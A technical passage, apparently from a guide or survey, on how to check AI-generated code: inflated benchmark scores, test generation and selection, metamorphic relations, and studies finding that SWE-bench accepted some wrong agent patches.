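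In April 2024, the EvalPlus maintainers cut MBPP+ from 399 tasks to 378 because some of the tests inherited from MBPP were wrong. They also improved the oracle and told users to expect pass@1 to rise by about four percentage points. The same programs could therefore score about four points higher on the new version, so scores from different versions of MBPP+ are hard to compare.

Surveys from 2025 still show a gap between scores on the original and enlarged test sets. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, gives results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) includes DeepSeek-R1 with a prompting method called MoT. For GPT-4.1, the HumanEval score comes from CodeSOTA, a website that collects benchmark results, and the HumanEval+ score comes from *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*.

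| Model | Original set | Enlarged set | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, HumanEval | 93.7% | 81.7% | 12.0 |
| o1, HumanEval | 92.4% | 89% | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with MoT, HumanEval | 95.1% | 88.4% | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with MoT, MBPP | 74.9% | 60.4% | 14.5 |
| GPT-4.1, HumanEval | 94.5% | 89.6% | 4.9 |

These comparisons are weaker than those in the 2023 paper, which ran the same programs on both sets of tests. A survey may take the two scores from different experiments, and MBPP+ contains fewer tasks than MBPP. Rewording a prompt can also change a score by more than the additional tests do. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* tried 27 prompts that varied the output format, the model's assigned role and the urgency of the request. GPT-4o's score on HumanEval+ ranged from 75.0% to 87.8%, and o3-mini's from 59.8% to 91.5%. Even with its best prompt,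 GPT-4.1 reached 90.9%, below the 94.5% that CodeSOTA lists for the original set.

It is unclear how much of a gap remains between HumanEval and HumanEval+ scores for models from 2026. CodeSOTA lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 96.3% on the original HumanEval and describes both HumanEval and MBPP as largely saturated, meaning the strongest models have little room to improve. But a score on the original tests does not show how many of the accepted programs would fail the larger HumanEval+ set. If a model scores 95% on HumanEval+, the gap is at most five points, because its original score cannot exceed 100%.

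The gaps for o1 and GPT-4.1 are much narrower than GPT-4's 12.2 points in 2023. The newer models may write better programs, or they may have trained on the HumanEval+ inputs and references, which have been public since 2023. The EvalPlus leaderboard leaves it to the companies that train the models to prevent such training. The inputs were unseen when Liu and colleagues generated them, but a tester can't assume that they still are. Researchers still use both sets, though *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026) adds 175 more recent contest problems to them. A tester who wants unseen inputs for a new program can run the generator again instead of downloading its old output.

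### Choosing a few tests from many

Running 764 tests is cheap for a short function, but not for a program that takes a minute per run. Liu and colleagues therefore looked for a small subset that would catch nearly as many wrong programs. They wrote down what the full set achieves as a list of requirements, then repeatedly picked the test that met the most outstanding requirements until none were left. They tried three kinds of requirement:

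- Branch coverage: the chosen tests must run every branch of the code that the full set runs, where a branch is one outcome of a decision such as an `if`.
- Mutants: the tests must detect every mutant that the full set detects. A mutant is a copy of a correct program with one deliberate fault, such as `<=` in place of `<`. (Input mutation changes the data; a mutant is a changed program.)
- Other models' mistakes: the tests must reject every wrong program by other models that the full set rejects.

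When they measured GPT-4, they selected the tests without using its programs, so the tests could not be tailored to its mistakes. Each reduced set also kept the original HumanEval tests. The last column shows how many programs the reduced set caught out of the 20 that only the full set had exposed.

| Rule for choosing tests | Tests per task | GPT-4's score | Wrong programs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
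| Original HumanEval only | 9.6 | 88.4% | 0 |
| Branch coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% | 4 |
| Mutants | 11.4 | 82.9% | 9 |
| Other models' mistakes | 13.8 | 78.7% | 16 |
| All three | 16.1 | 78.0% | 17 |
| Full HumanEval+ | 764.1 | 76.2% | 20 |

Choosing tests by branch coverage or by mutants gave almost the same number of tests, but the tests chosen with mutants caught more than twice as many wrong programs. Task 58 shows why coverage is a poor guide. Its function has no branches, so any input runs every line, even an input for which the answer comes out sorted by luck. To catch a mutant, the tester must choose an input on which a fault changes the output.

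Selecting tests by the real mistakes they catch worked even better, although it also selected more tests. Its weakness is that a new model may make mistakes earlier models did not. The combined set missed three wrong programs each from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, the two strongest models in this experiment, and at most one from any of the other 17. The weaker models also had fewer such programs to catch, so this is only a hint that stronger models make less familiar mistakes. A tester who keeps wrong programs from earlier projects can use them the same way, but should add mutants for faults the collection lacks.

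The time saved by using the reduced test set can be modest. EvalPlus stops testing a program at its first failure by default, and the reported saving is 23% or a little more.

### Random inputs, fuzzing and symbolic execution

Random generation is the simplest alternative, and it often works. About one in 50 random strings of twenty lower-case letters exposes the fault in `longest_run`. If the strings contain only the letters a and b, long runs are more common, and about one string in 14 exposes it. But a careless generator would be almost useless for task 58. Two lists of five random numbers between one and a million share an element about once in 40,000 tries, so on nearly every test the faulty function would correctly return an empty list.

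Property-based testing gives the tester control over this. She describes what valid inputs look like and states a property that every output must have, such as agreement with the reference solution's output. A tool such as Hypothesis, a Python library, generates random inputs that fit the description, and when one breaks the property, it looks for a simpler input that breaks it too. For task 58, she could ask for lists of numbers between 0 and 20, so that the lists often overlap. The description also serves as an input contract, because the tool builds valid inputs from the start and discards fewer. The quality of the description depends on how well she guesses where faults might be.

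A coverage-guided fuzzer, such as the one He and colleagues use to compare candidates, keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the code and changes them further. The fuzzer can thus get deep into a program with many branches, and it is particularly good at causing crashes. In task 58, the first input leaves no new code to reach, so the fuzzer gets no guidance. Liu and colleagues also found the traditional methods unsuitable for benchmarks of Python functions. Python code need not declare the types of its inputs, and a tool that doesn't account for what a function is supposed to do cannot produce meaningful inputs for every function.

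Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown, collects the conditions that lead down each path through the program, and uses a solver to find an input that meets them. Suppose a function contains a fault that appears only if `x * x == 1522756` for a positive `x`. A random generator that draws from a million numbers will probably need hundreds of thousands of attempts, but a solver can calculate that `x` must be 1234.

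The main obstacle is the number of paths. Each character of a string after the first either repeats the one before it or does not, so `longest_run` has 2¹⁹, or 524,288, paths for strings of twenty characters. Even covering every path can miss a fault, because the solver finds an input for each path through the candidate, but the output may happen to be right for that input. The method is most useful for finding rare conditions in short code when there is a reference to check the results against.

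In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared several test generators on 270 recent problems from three programming-contest sites, with about 41 wrong human-submitted programs per problem. They allowed each generator 50 tests per problem, then measured the share of wrong programs that the tests rejected and the share of problems for which the tests rejected every known wrong program.

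| Source of the tests | Wrong programs rejected | Problems with all wrong programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| TestChain, where a model writes the tests | 68.3% | 11.9% |
| EvalPlus | 71.1% | 15.2% |
| Random inputs, as in LiveCodeBench | 81.1% | 16.7% |
| SAGA, the researchers' own method | 90.6% | 32.6% |

EvalPlus did worse than random inputs here. The limit of 50 tests put it at a disadvantage, because it can generate thousands of inputs with little compute. But making small changes to existing inputs, as EvalPlus does, may also be a poor way to reach the large and unusual cases that contest problems depend on. EvalPlus caught every known wrong program on 38.1% of the easy problems and only 5.6% of the hard ones.

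SAGA gives a language model ten correct human solutions to each problem, along with pairs of programs by the same person, one wrong and a later one correct. The model writes short scripts that generate inputs likely to distinguish wrong programs from correct ones, and a reference supplies the answers. The wrong programs given to the model apparently came from the same pool that Ma and colleagues used for scoring, which would inflate SAGA's score. But a version given only correct solutions still rejected 88.0% of the wrong programs, well above the rate for random inputs. SAGA still missed at least one known wrong program on two-thirds of the problems.

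More random inputs did not close the gap. In a larger trial on problems from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, 100 random tests rejected 82.9% of the wrong programs, and 50 of SAGA's rejected 93.8%. Ma and colleagues explain the limit by correlation between tests. If *n* tests each have an average chance *p* of exposing an error, and their results have an average correlation ρ, then

$$\text{detection rate} \approx 1-(1-p)^{m}, \qquad m=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

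Here *m* is the number of independent tests that would detect as many errors as the *n* correlated ones. With *p* = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, 50 tests are equivalent to 14.5 independent ones and detect 78% of errors. A thousand tests detect 87%, and adding more can't raise that above 88%.

The formula is an approximation for a whole collection of wrong programs. For any single program, independently drawn inputs are independent tests, and enough of them will expose any fault the generator can trigger. The curve flattens because some programs fail on far fewer inputs than others. If half the programs fail on one input in ten and half on one in a million, 50 tests will catch almost all of the first half and almost none of the second, and 5,000 tests will do hardly any better. When new inputs stop finding faults, the tester should change the generator before adding more inputs.

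### Tests written by language models

A language model can also write complete tests, with inputs and expected outputs. This needs no reference program, but the model may get the expected outputs wrong. Ma and colleagues asked three open models for 50 tests per problem, and had to discard most of them because they conflicted with a correct solution. The remaining tests often rejected fewer than 60% of the wrong human programs. The models' own solutions passed these tests much more often than they passed AtCoder's official tests. A model that overlooks a special case when it writes a program is likely to overlook it again when it writes the tests.

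Generating expected outputs with a correct solution keeps wrong answers out of a test suite, but the inputs can still miss bugs. LiveCodeBench uses a model to help produce its inputs and a correct solution to produce the outputs. Ma and colleagues took model-written programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming-practice website with a large private collection of tests. LeetCode's judge rejected 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones. Some of the rejected programs may have been too slow rather than wrong, since such judges also enforce time limits. If the 40% rate held for a model that scored 50% on LiveCodeBench's hard problems, its score under LeetCode's judge would be 30%.

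LiveCodeBench's tests did even worse on programs written by people. On 101 AtCoder problems, with 40 tests per problem, they rejected 78.9% of the wrong human submissions, while SAGA's tests rejected 93.4%. Ma and colleagues found that the models' errors clustered tightly, whereas human errors were spread widely. They argue that model-generated tests are good at catching the kinds of mistakes models make but poor at catching others.

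The problem seems to affect AI-written code too, so using tests suited to the mistakes that models make may not solve it. The programs that slipped through in the LeetCode result were written by models. When Ma and colleagues graded models on the shared AtCoder problems, the average pass@1 was also about 10% lower, in relative terms, with SAGA's tests than with LiveCodeBench's. Tests that catch a wider range of human errors therefore seem to catch more of the models' errors too.

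Combining tests from different models is an easy way to improve a test set. Ma and colleagues measured the share of problems on which a test set rejected every wrong program, averaged over test sets of up to 50 tests. On problems from the contest site Codeforces, random tests from DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.20 and those from Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.17, but a mixture of the two scored 0.26, probably because each model's tests caught wrong programs that the other's missed.

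The model that writes the best code may not generate the best tests. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) scored nine recent models on writing functions and generating tests for finite element analysis, a method for simulating physical structures. Claude Fable 5.1 was the best at writing functions, with 87.1% passing, but came eighth at generating tests. GPT-6 Astra was the best at generating tests, and GPT-5.6 Luna came third despite being the worst at writing functions.

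## Checking relations between outputs when no reference exists

Most of the test generators in the previous section relied on a reference program for the right answers. Without one, a tester can still check the candidate against metamorphic relations. The procedure takes only a few lines of Python:

```python
def obeys(program, source, transform, related):
    follow_up = transform(source)
    return related(program(source), program(follow_up))
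```

For `longest_run`, `transform` would reverse the string and `related` would check that the two answers are equal. The source inputs can come from any of the generators already described. Zheng and colleagues also allow relations among more than two inputs, and follow-up inputs that depend on the first output. For example, a tester who wants to check that the lengths of the two parts of a shortest route add up to the total can't choose a point on the route until the program has returned the route.

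### Five kinds of relation

Many relations belong to one of five kinds:

```python
# Invariance: the order of the list doesn't matter
assert median(xs[::-1]) == median(xs)

# Scaling: tripling every number triples the answer
assert median([3 * x for x in xs]) == 3 * median(xs)

# Monotonic change: raising one number can't lower the answer
assert median([xs[0] + 1] + xs[1:]) >= median(xs)

# Inverse: the second function undoes the first
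assert decompress(compress(data)) == data

# Composition: two steps give the same result as one larger step
assert rotate(rotate(xs, 2), 3) == rotate(xs, 5)
```

Here `median` returns the middle value of a list of whole numbers, and `rotate` moves a given number of items from the front of a list to the back. A wrong program can easily satisfy several relations at once. For example, a function that returned the smallest number instead of the median would pass all three median checks.

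An inverse relation tests two functions together by checking that one reverses the other. *MR-Coupler* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Java function that should encrypt a text with the caller's key but uses a built-in default key instead. The output looks like any other encrypted text, so nobody would notice the fault by reading it. But the matching function can't recover the original text when it decrypts the output with the caller's key. The check still passes if the caller's key happens to be the default one, and it would also pass if both functions returned their input unchanged.

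### A shortest-path function

Suppose a model has written a function that returns the length of the shortest route between two places in a network of one-way roads. Every road has a positive length. Let $d_G(s,t)$ be the shortest distance from $s$ to $t$ in network $G$. Three relations must hold:

$$d_{\pi(G)}(\pi(s),\pi(t)) = d_G(s,t), \qquad d_{cG}(s,t) = c\,d_G(s,t), \qquad d_{G+e}(s,t) \le d_G(s,t)$$

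- Renaming: if π gives every place a new name, the distance stays the same.
- Scaling: if every road becomes *c* times as long, so does every route, and the shortest route is still the shortest.
- Adding a road: if the network gains a road *e*, the distance can't increase, because all the old routes are still open.

This candidate always takes the shortest road out of the place it has reached, and returns infinity if it gets stuck:

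```python
def greedy_length(roads, start, goal):
    total, here, visited = 0, start, {start}
    while here != goal:
        options = {p: d for p, d in roads[here].items()
                   if p not in visited}
        if not options:
            return float("inf")
        here = min(options, key=options.get)
        total += options[here]
        visited.add(here)
    return total
```

In a network with roads of length 2 from S to A, 2 from A to T, and 9 from B to T, the function goes from S to T through A and correctly returns 4. The tester then adds a road of length 1 from S to B. The function takes it because 1 is less than 2, then has to follow the road of length 9 to T. It returns 10, although the route of length 4 is still open. Adding a road can't increase the shortest distance, so the tester can tell that the function is faulty without knowing the correct distance in either network.

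Renaming and scaling would not have exposed the fault, since neither changes which road out of a place is the shortest. But all three relations miss some much cruder faults. The table adds two more programs, one that always returns 0 and one that returns twice the true distance:

| Network | Correct program | Greedy | Always 0 | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Places renamed | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
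| All lengths tripled | 12 | 12 | 0 | 24 |
| Road from S to B added | 4 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Only one road, of length 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

The programs that return 0 or double the distance satisfy all three relations on this network and every other. The relations that Chen, Cheung and Yiu used for shortest paths don't catch them either, because doubled distances are still the same in both directions and still add up along the route. All of these relations compare outputs only with one another, so they can't detect an error that multiplies every output by the same factor.

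The check in the last row of the table catches both programs. If the network is a single road, the distance must equal that road's length, and the tester can generate any number of such networks. But a program could return the correct distance for these networks and still return 0 whenever there is more than one route.

The tester can make a stronger check if the function also returns the route. If the route exists and its roads add up to the reported distance, that distance can't be too low. The relation about adding a road ensures that it can't be too high. In a network that contains only the roads of the shortest route, the function has just one route to report, so its answer is right. If adding the remaining roads one at a time never increases the answer, the answer for the full network can't exceed the shortest distance.

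A function that always finds a route where one exists and passes both checks on every network is therefore correct, although a tester can try only some networks. By contrast, many incorrect functions would pass the renaming and scaling checks on every network.

### Where relations come from

The relations for shortest paths follow from the definition of distance. In other subjects, a tester may need an expert who knows how the results should behave. Some developers have written relations into their tests, but Xu and colleagues cite a study that found them in only 1% of test cases. A language model can also propose relations after reading the documentation or the code.

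An invalid relation causes false rejections, because a correct program can break it. This can happen even if the idea behind the relation is right. Suppose the tester adds a road with the line `roads["S"]["A"] = 7`. If a road of length 2 already runs from S to A, this line replaces it instead of adding another. The replacement raises the shortest distance in the original network from 4 to 9, and the test rejects a correct program for reporting 9.

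Models also generate relations that hold only in special cases. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a class has an ordinary encryption function and a variant that accepts a custom alphabet. The model generated a relation requiring both functions to always give the same result, but this is true only if the variant is given the default alphabet.

*Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (2025) found no automated safeguard for the quality of such properties, and relied on careful prompts and human filtering. Xu and colleagues offer a partial safeguard based on mutants. They test each proposed relation on about ten further inputs, using both the original program and a mutant, and keep the relation if the tests pass more often on the original or if all of them pass on both. They discarded the false relation about alphabets because it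 passed 20% of its tests on the original and 100% on a mutant that ignored the custom alphabet.

This filter relies on the original program being mostly right. If an AI-written candidate is badly wrong, a valid relation may fail equally often on the candidate and the mutant, and the filter will discard the relation. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the filter reduced false alarms from 9.4% to 5.5% of the tests that could run, while the number of real bugs found fell only from 24 to 22.

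A relation taken from documentation at least gives the tester something to cite if a developer disputes the failure. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed 83 studies of oracles that involve language models and found that just over half reached their verdicts without any specification. They suggest asking, for every such oracle, what one could cite to defend its verdict.

### How often model-proposed relations are right

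Zheng and colleagues describe an early study in which ChatGPT proposed relations for nine systems. Some were correct, but many were vague, unjustified or wrong. More recent methods give the model more information. For example, Xu and colleagues' tool looks for functions that belong together, such as one that adds an item to a collection and one that lists the items. It then asks the model for a relation between them and supplies examples of how to call them.

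Xu and colleagues tried this on 100 Java methods. With DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode, 84% of the generated tests ran, related at least two calls, and passed on the latest version of the code, which the researchers assumed to be correct. When they simply asked the same model for metamorphic tests, 55% did. A test can pass even if its relation is wrong, so two people also examined one randomly chosen test for each method. They judged 89 correct and 8 incorrect, and could not decide on 3.

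The tests detected 22 of 50 real bugs, compared with 7 for the simpler prompt. The tool found only 13 when it did not try each relation on additional inputs. Many of the bugs it missed depended on business rules that the model could not infer from the code of a single method. The detection rate may be lower for bugs in general, because human-written metamorphic tests had already exposed all 50.

In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) measured how many of the failures reported by model-written tests are real. They built an agent that reads Python code and its documentation, writes property-based tests, runs them and reports suspected bugs. The properties tested can be metamorphic relations or conditions on a single output. They ran the agent on 100 popular packages and reviewed a sample of its reports. They judged 56% to be valid bugs, and 32% to be both valid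 and worth sending to the developers. Of the 21 reports that scored highest on a ranking scheme, 86% were valid.

Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, ran the same agent with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on ten large programs, including databases and compilers. The tests produced 627 distinct failures. The researchers checked 30 of them, and 9 (30%) were real faults (95% confidence interval 17% to 48%). A simpler tool that never runs its own tests found 4 real faults in a sample of 30, but the samples are too small to show that the agent is better.

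The fall from 56% to 30% doesn't show that the newer model is worse. Maaz and colleagues reviewed reports that the agent had already checked for false alarms, while Naziri and colleagues counted every distinct failure when they ran the finished tests for longer. Their programs were also harder to test, because many take queries or source code as input, and a random query or program is often invalid.

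The tests raised many false alarms, but they also found faults that matter. Naziri and colleagues sent 180 reports to the developers, of which 44 described bugs that other people had reported independently. Developers confirmed 65 of the remaining 136, rejected 3, and had not yet answered the rest. One failing test compared two functions in the PostgreSQL database. The first returns the *n*th value in a group of rows, and the second returns all the values as a list, so the first function's result should equal the *n*th item of the list. For one unusual choice of rows, the list contained a value but the first function returned nothing.

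Most of the bugs the agent found were wrong results like this one, which a fuzzer that looks only for crashes would miss. On the two compilers, the agent's tests exposed 4 crashes, and a specialised fuzzer called MetaMut exposed 23, with none in common.

A valid property can still be too weak. Naziri and colleagues give the example of a test that only checks whether a sorting function's output is in order. A function that loses items can still pass, so the tester must also check that the output contains the same items as the input.

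### Rewording the task instead of changing the input

Wang and Zhu (2024), in *Validating LLM-Generated Programs with Metamorphic Prompt Testing*, avoid having to find a relation for each task. They use one general rule: if two descriptions of a task mean the same thing, a model should write programs that behave the same way. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask the model to write the candidate from the original description.
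2. Ask the model to reword the description several times, without changing the function's name, its types or the examples, and to write a program from each version.
3. Generate 20 inputs by fuzzing the candidate.
4. Run all the programs on these inputs, and flag the candidate if more than half of the other programs differ from it on at least one input.

A version of GPT-4 wrote incorrect programs for 24 of the 164 HumanEval tasks. With five prompts, the method flagged 18 of the incorrect programs (75%) and 12 of the 140 correct ones (8.6%). Discarding every flagged program would have raised the share of correct programs among those left from 85% to 96%, but would also have removed those 12 correct ones.

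| Version of the method | Wrong programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Three prompts | 58.3% | 6.5% |
| Five prompts | 75.0% | 8.6% |
| Seven prompts | 75.0% | 11.4% |
| The same wording five times | 58.3% | 7.1% |
| Five prompts, flagging any disagreement | 83.3% | 22.1% |

The method found four more wrong programs by rewording the task than by repeating the same prompt, but with only 24 wrong programs in total, this is weak evidence that rewording helps. Wang and Zhu also relied on HumanEval's original tests to decide which programs were correct. Liu and colleagues had shown that these tests accept many wrong programs, so some of the 12 false alarms may have been real faults, and the method may have missed more than six wrong programs.

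The method missed wrong programs mainly when the reworded descriptions were almost identical and led to programs with the same mistake. It flagged correct programs when the reworded descriptions were more like one another than like the original. One task was to write a function that removes every number occurring more than once, so `[1, 2, 2, 3]` should become `[1, 3]`. In the reworded versions, the function had to eliminate "duplicate" or "repeating" numbers, which a programmer could easily take to mean keeping one copy of each. If most of the other programs return `[1, 2, 3]`, the method will flag the correct candidate.

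Despite its name, metamorphic prompt testing relies on a rule about the model that writes the programs, not a metamorphic relation of the programs themselves. The tester runs all the programs on the same inputs and compares their outputs, so in practice this is differential testing with references that nobody has reason to trust. A correct program can fail this test because the others are wrong, but it will always satisfy a valid relation of its own task. If the model wrote `greedy_length` from every version of the task, the programs would all agree and the comparison would miss the fault, which the relation about adding a road would still expose.

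Agreement is also weak evidence when the programs make the same errors. Mughal and Bilal consider agreement among programs from one model less independent than a comparison between existing implementations, and much less independent than a comparison with a separately developed reference. They base this ranking on a conceptual argument, not on measurements. The main advantage of Wang and Zhu's method is that it needs only the task description.

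### Provably valid relations for optimisation models

An optimisation model describes a decision, such as how many vans and trucks to send, together with the limits on it and a total to minimise or maximise. A program called a solver then calculates the best choice. Language models can translate a description in ordinary words into such a model, but the result may run without errors and solve the wrong problem. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, test these models with relations that they derive from optimisation theory:

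- Raising a capacity, such as a budget, can't make the best result worse.
- Raising a requirement, such as the demand to meet, can't make the best result better.
- If the model only minimises costs and every requirement becomes zero, the lowest cost must be exactly zero.
- Making an activity prohibitively expensive must have the same effect as removing it.
- If two activities play identical parts in the problem, swapping all their numbers must leave the result unchanged.

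The proof for capacities resembles the argument about adding a road. A larger budget still allows every plan that the smaller one allowed, so the best plan can't get worse. Li and Hai prove that a model which gives every number in the description its proper role will pass all the tests if certain conditions hold, and they check those conditions before running each test.

Li and Hai first applied the tests to 326 correct models from a public collection, and none failed. For comparison, they tried an existing method that makes an extreme change to a number, for example by cutting a capacity to a thousandth of its value, and reports a fault if the best result changes by less than 5%. It flagged 54.9% of the same models. If a resource is plentiful, or another limit is tighter, a correct model's best result may hardly change. They prove that no choice of threshold can remove these false alarms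 and still leave a useful test.

They then inserted single errors into the correct models to make 6,947 mutants. The table gives detection rates for eight of the eleven kinds of error. For the middle column, the tester has a complete, correct formulation of the problem, which shows where each test applies, while for the last column she knows only the role of each number.

| Error | Complete formulation known | Only the roles known |
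|---|---|---|
| Minimising instead of maximising, or the reverse | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Limit reversed, such as "at least" for "at most" | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| Limit left out | 42.9% | 0.0% |
| Values of two limits swapped | 41.4% | 16.5% |
| Cost or profit term left out | 44.2% | 19.9% |
| One number ten times too large | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| Whole total doubled | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Limit added that never has any effect | 0.0% | 0.0% |

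The last column is the better guide for a tester without a reference. Detection across all eleven kinds of error fell from 44.5% to 29.2% when the tester knew only the roles. But the tests can also find faults that a single stored answer would miss. Of the mutants with errors that the tests could in principle detect, 23.8% still gave the correct result for the original numbers. With the complete formulation, the tests caught 40.4% of those mutants.

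Li and Hai also prove that checking relations between outputs cannot detect some errors. Multiplying the whole total by a positive number is like doubling every distance in the shortest-path example. The results keep their order and ratios, and a required zero stays zero, so a test that depends only on such features can't detect the error. Li and Hai call this error harmless because the best plan doesn't change. That is true for someone who needs only the plan, but someone who uses a doubled cost to set a budget will set it twice as high as necessary.

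The tests also can't detect an extra limit that affects none of the tested inputs, though it may affect untested ones.

A unit error in one number can pass every test that changes only that number, but swapping the number with another can expose it. Suppose a company can sell ten items in total, choosing between two products with profits of 3 and 5 per item. The best total profit is 50. A faulty model multiplies the first product's profit by ten, so it uses 30 and 5 and returns 300. Raising the first profit still raises the result, as it should. If the tester swaps the two profits, the result should stay the same because the products are otherwise interchangeable, but the model uses 50 and 3 and returns 500.

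The proofs assume that the tester has given every number its correct role, but Li and Hai had a language model extract the roles from the description. When they tested models written by Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, the tests flagged 155 of the 562 that gave the right numerical answer. On inspection, 36 of the 155 were faulty. The other 119 flags came from mistakes in the extracted roles or labels, such as treating a cost per item as a requirement.

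Li and Hai reduced the problem by skipping tests where the extracted role contradicted how the model used the number. Flags on models with the right answer fell from 155 to 13, but the share of wrong-answer models that the tests caught also fell, from 27.6% to 15.9%.

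## Comparing patches and whole programs with the originals

The candidates in the earlier sections were mostly single functions that take an argument and return a value. AI agents also edit large existing programs and write complete new ones. A tester can still run two versions on the same inputs and compare the results, but it is harder to give both the same input and to observe everything they do.

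### State, files and dependencies

Suppose a model rewrites the function that cancels an order in an online shop. Both versions return `True`, so the new one passes a test that compares only return values. But the old version also puts the items back in stock and the new one doesn't, a difference that is visible only in the database.

The database is also part of the input. If the tester runs one version after the other on the same database, the second will find that the order is already cancelled. A fair comparison takes four steps:

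1. Save the starting files and database, and give each version its own copy.
2. Use the same versions of all libraries, and fix the clock and the random seed.
3. Run the same sequence of calls on both versions. Some faults need more than one call, such as restocking the items twice when a customer cancels twice.
4. Compare the return values, the errors, and the files and database that each version leaves behind.

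If the new version needs a newer library, the tester can first run the old version with that library to see which differences come from the library change alone.

### What a patch should change

A patch is a set of edits to an existing program. Developers usually write one to resolve an issue, which is a report of a bug or a request for a feature. A patched program that behaves exactly like the old one has failed, so the tester can't simply require the two to agree. Let *A* be the set of inputs, including the starting state, for which the issue asks for new behaviour. If *O* is the old program and *N*(*x*) is the result that the issue asks for, the candidate *C* should satisfy

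$$C(x) = \begin{cases} N(x) & \text{if } x \in A \\ O(x) & \text{if } x \notin A \end{cases}$$

The tester can use the old program as the reference outside *A*, but needs another oracle inside it, such as the developers' own patch if they have written one. Deciding where *A* ends can be hard because an issue often describes only one example.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) gives an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy refuses to create a point with imaginary coordinates. A user reported that it also refused points with real coordinates, such as (1, 2), when automatic evaluation was off. SymPy checked each coordinate with a function that returns the imaginary part of a number. With evaluation off, this function returned an unevaluated expression, which Python treated as true even though its value was zero.

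An AI agent called CodeStory resolved the issue by skipping the check whenever evaluation was off. The developers instead changed the check to test whether the imaginary part was actually nonzero.

| Point, with evaluation off | Old program | CodeStory's patch | Developers' patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | Error | Accepts | Accepts |
| (*i*, 1) | Error | Accepts | Error |

The first point is in *A*, because the issue is a request for SymPy to accept it. The second is outside *A*, so the error should remain. CodeStory's patch removed the error but still passed the benchmark's tests.

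### How PatchDiff separates two patches

That benchmark, SWE-bench, contains 2,294 real issues from 12 Python projects. An agent receives the issue and the code as it stood at the time, and writes a patch. The benchmark then runs the project developers' tests, including at least one that failed before the developers' fix and must now pass. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected after hiring 93 developers to check for unclear issues and unsuitable tests.

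Wang, Pradel and Liu built PatchDiff to find tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. It works as follows:

1. Skip the AI patch if its code is identical to the developers' patch apart from comments.
2. Run the project's tests on both patched versions, and trace the calls from each test to any function that either patch changed. The first function that a test calls on the way becomes a target.
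3. Keep at most ten targets, preferring those with the fewest calls between them and the changed code.
4. For each target, give a language model both patches, the surrounding code and an example of how an existing test calls the target. Ask it to work out how the patches differ and to write a test that exposes the difference. Collect ten answers.
5. If a test fails on both versions, show the model the result and let it repair the test, up to twice.
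6. Run each promising test 20 times on each version. Keep it only if it passes every time on one version and fails at least once on the other.

PatchDiff tests the functions that developers already test directly, because developers usually have definite expectations about those functions. A test that called an internal helper function could pass it a value that the rest of the program never would pass. For the SymPy patch, the model wrote a test that created the point (*i*, 1) with evaluation off.

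The researchers also tried two general test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, on 133 AI patches. PatchDiff found a difference for 56 of them, and the other two found none. However, Pynguin produced tests for only 3 of the patches and CoverUp for only 40, mostly because of errors and trouble setting up the projects. The comparison therefore reflects the difficulty of running such tools on real projects more than the quality of their tests.

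### How many accepted patches were wrong

Wang and colleagues studied 877 patches by three agents that SWE-bench Verified had accepted as correct. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. The researchers ran all the test files in each project, excluding tests of coding style and tests that gave inconsistent results, and 7.8% of the accepted patches failed. PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the accepted patches.

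| Agent | Reported score | Accepted patches | Failed other developer tests | Behaved differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 62.2% | 311 | 26 | 91 |
| LearnByInteract | 60.2% | 301 | 23 | 97 |
| OpenHands | 53.0% | 265 | 19 | 72 |

The researchers examined 77 of the 260 differing patches to find out how many were wrong. They judged 22 (28.6%) to be wrong and 4 to be correct, and could not decide on the other 51.

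In one undecided case, users of the plotting library Matplotlib got an error when they saved a figure to a file. The developers' patch and the AI patch both removed the error. After the figure was reloaded, the developers' version still gave access to its canvas, the object it is drawn on, while the AI version set the canvas to `None`. Neither result contradicts the issue, which didn't mention the canvas.

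To estimate the effect on scores, Wang and colleagues assumed that 28.6% of all 260 differing patches were wrong, or about 74. Another 23 patches had failed the wider developer tests without PatchDiff finding a difference. That makes about 97 wrong patches out of 877, or 11%, and would mean that the agents' scores were on average 6.4 percentage points too high. (The paper's abstract gives 6.2.)

This estimate counts every undecided patch as correct. If all of them were wrong, the scores would be about 18 points too high. The uncertainty comes mainly from vague issues, so examining more patches in the same way would not remove it.

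Of the 22 wrong patches, eleven resolved the issue but broke something unrelated, and three made an unnecessary extra change. In all fourteen, the fault lay outside *A*, where a tester could have used the old program as the reference. Six others resolved the issue for only some inputs, and two contained plain errors, such as a reference to an undefined exception type.

Running all the project's tests would have caught half of the 22 wrong patches, and it needs no new tests. The tester can also look for edits that the issue doesn't seem to require, since faulty additions of this kind accounted for 8 of the 22.

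### UTBoost's count of wrongly accepted patches

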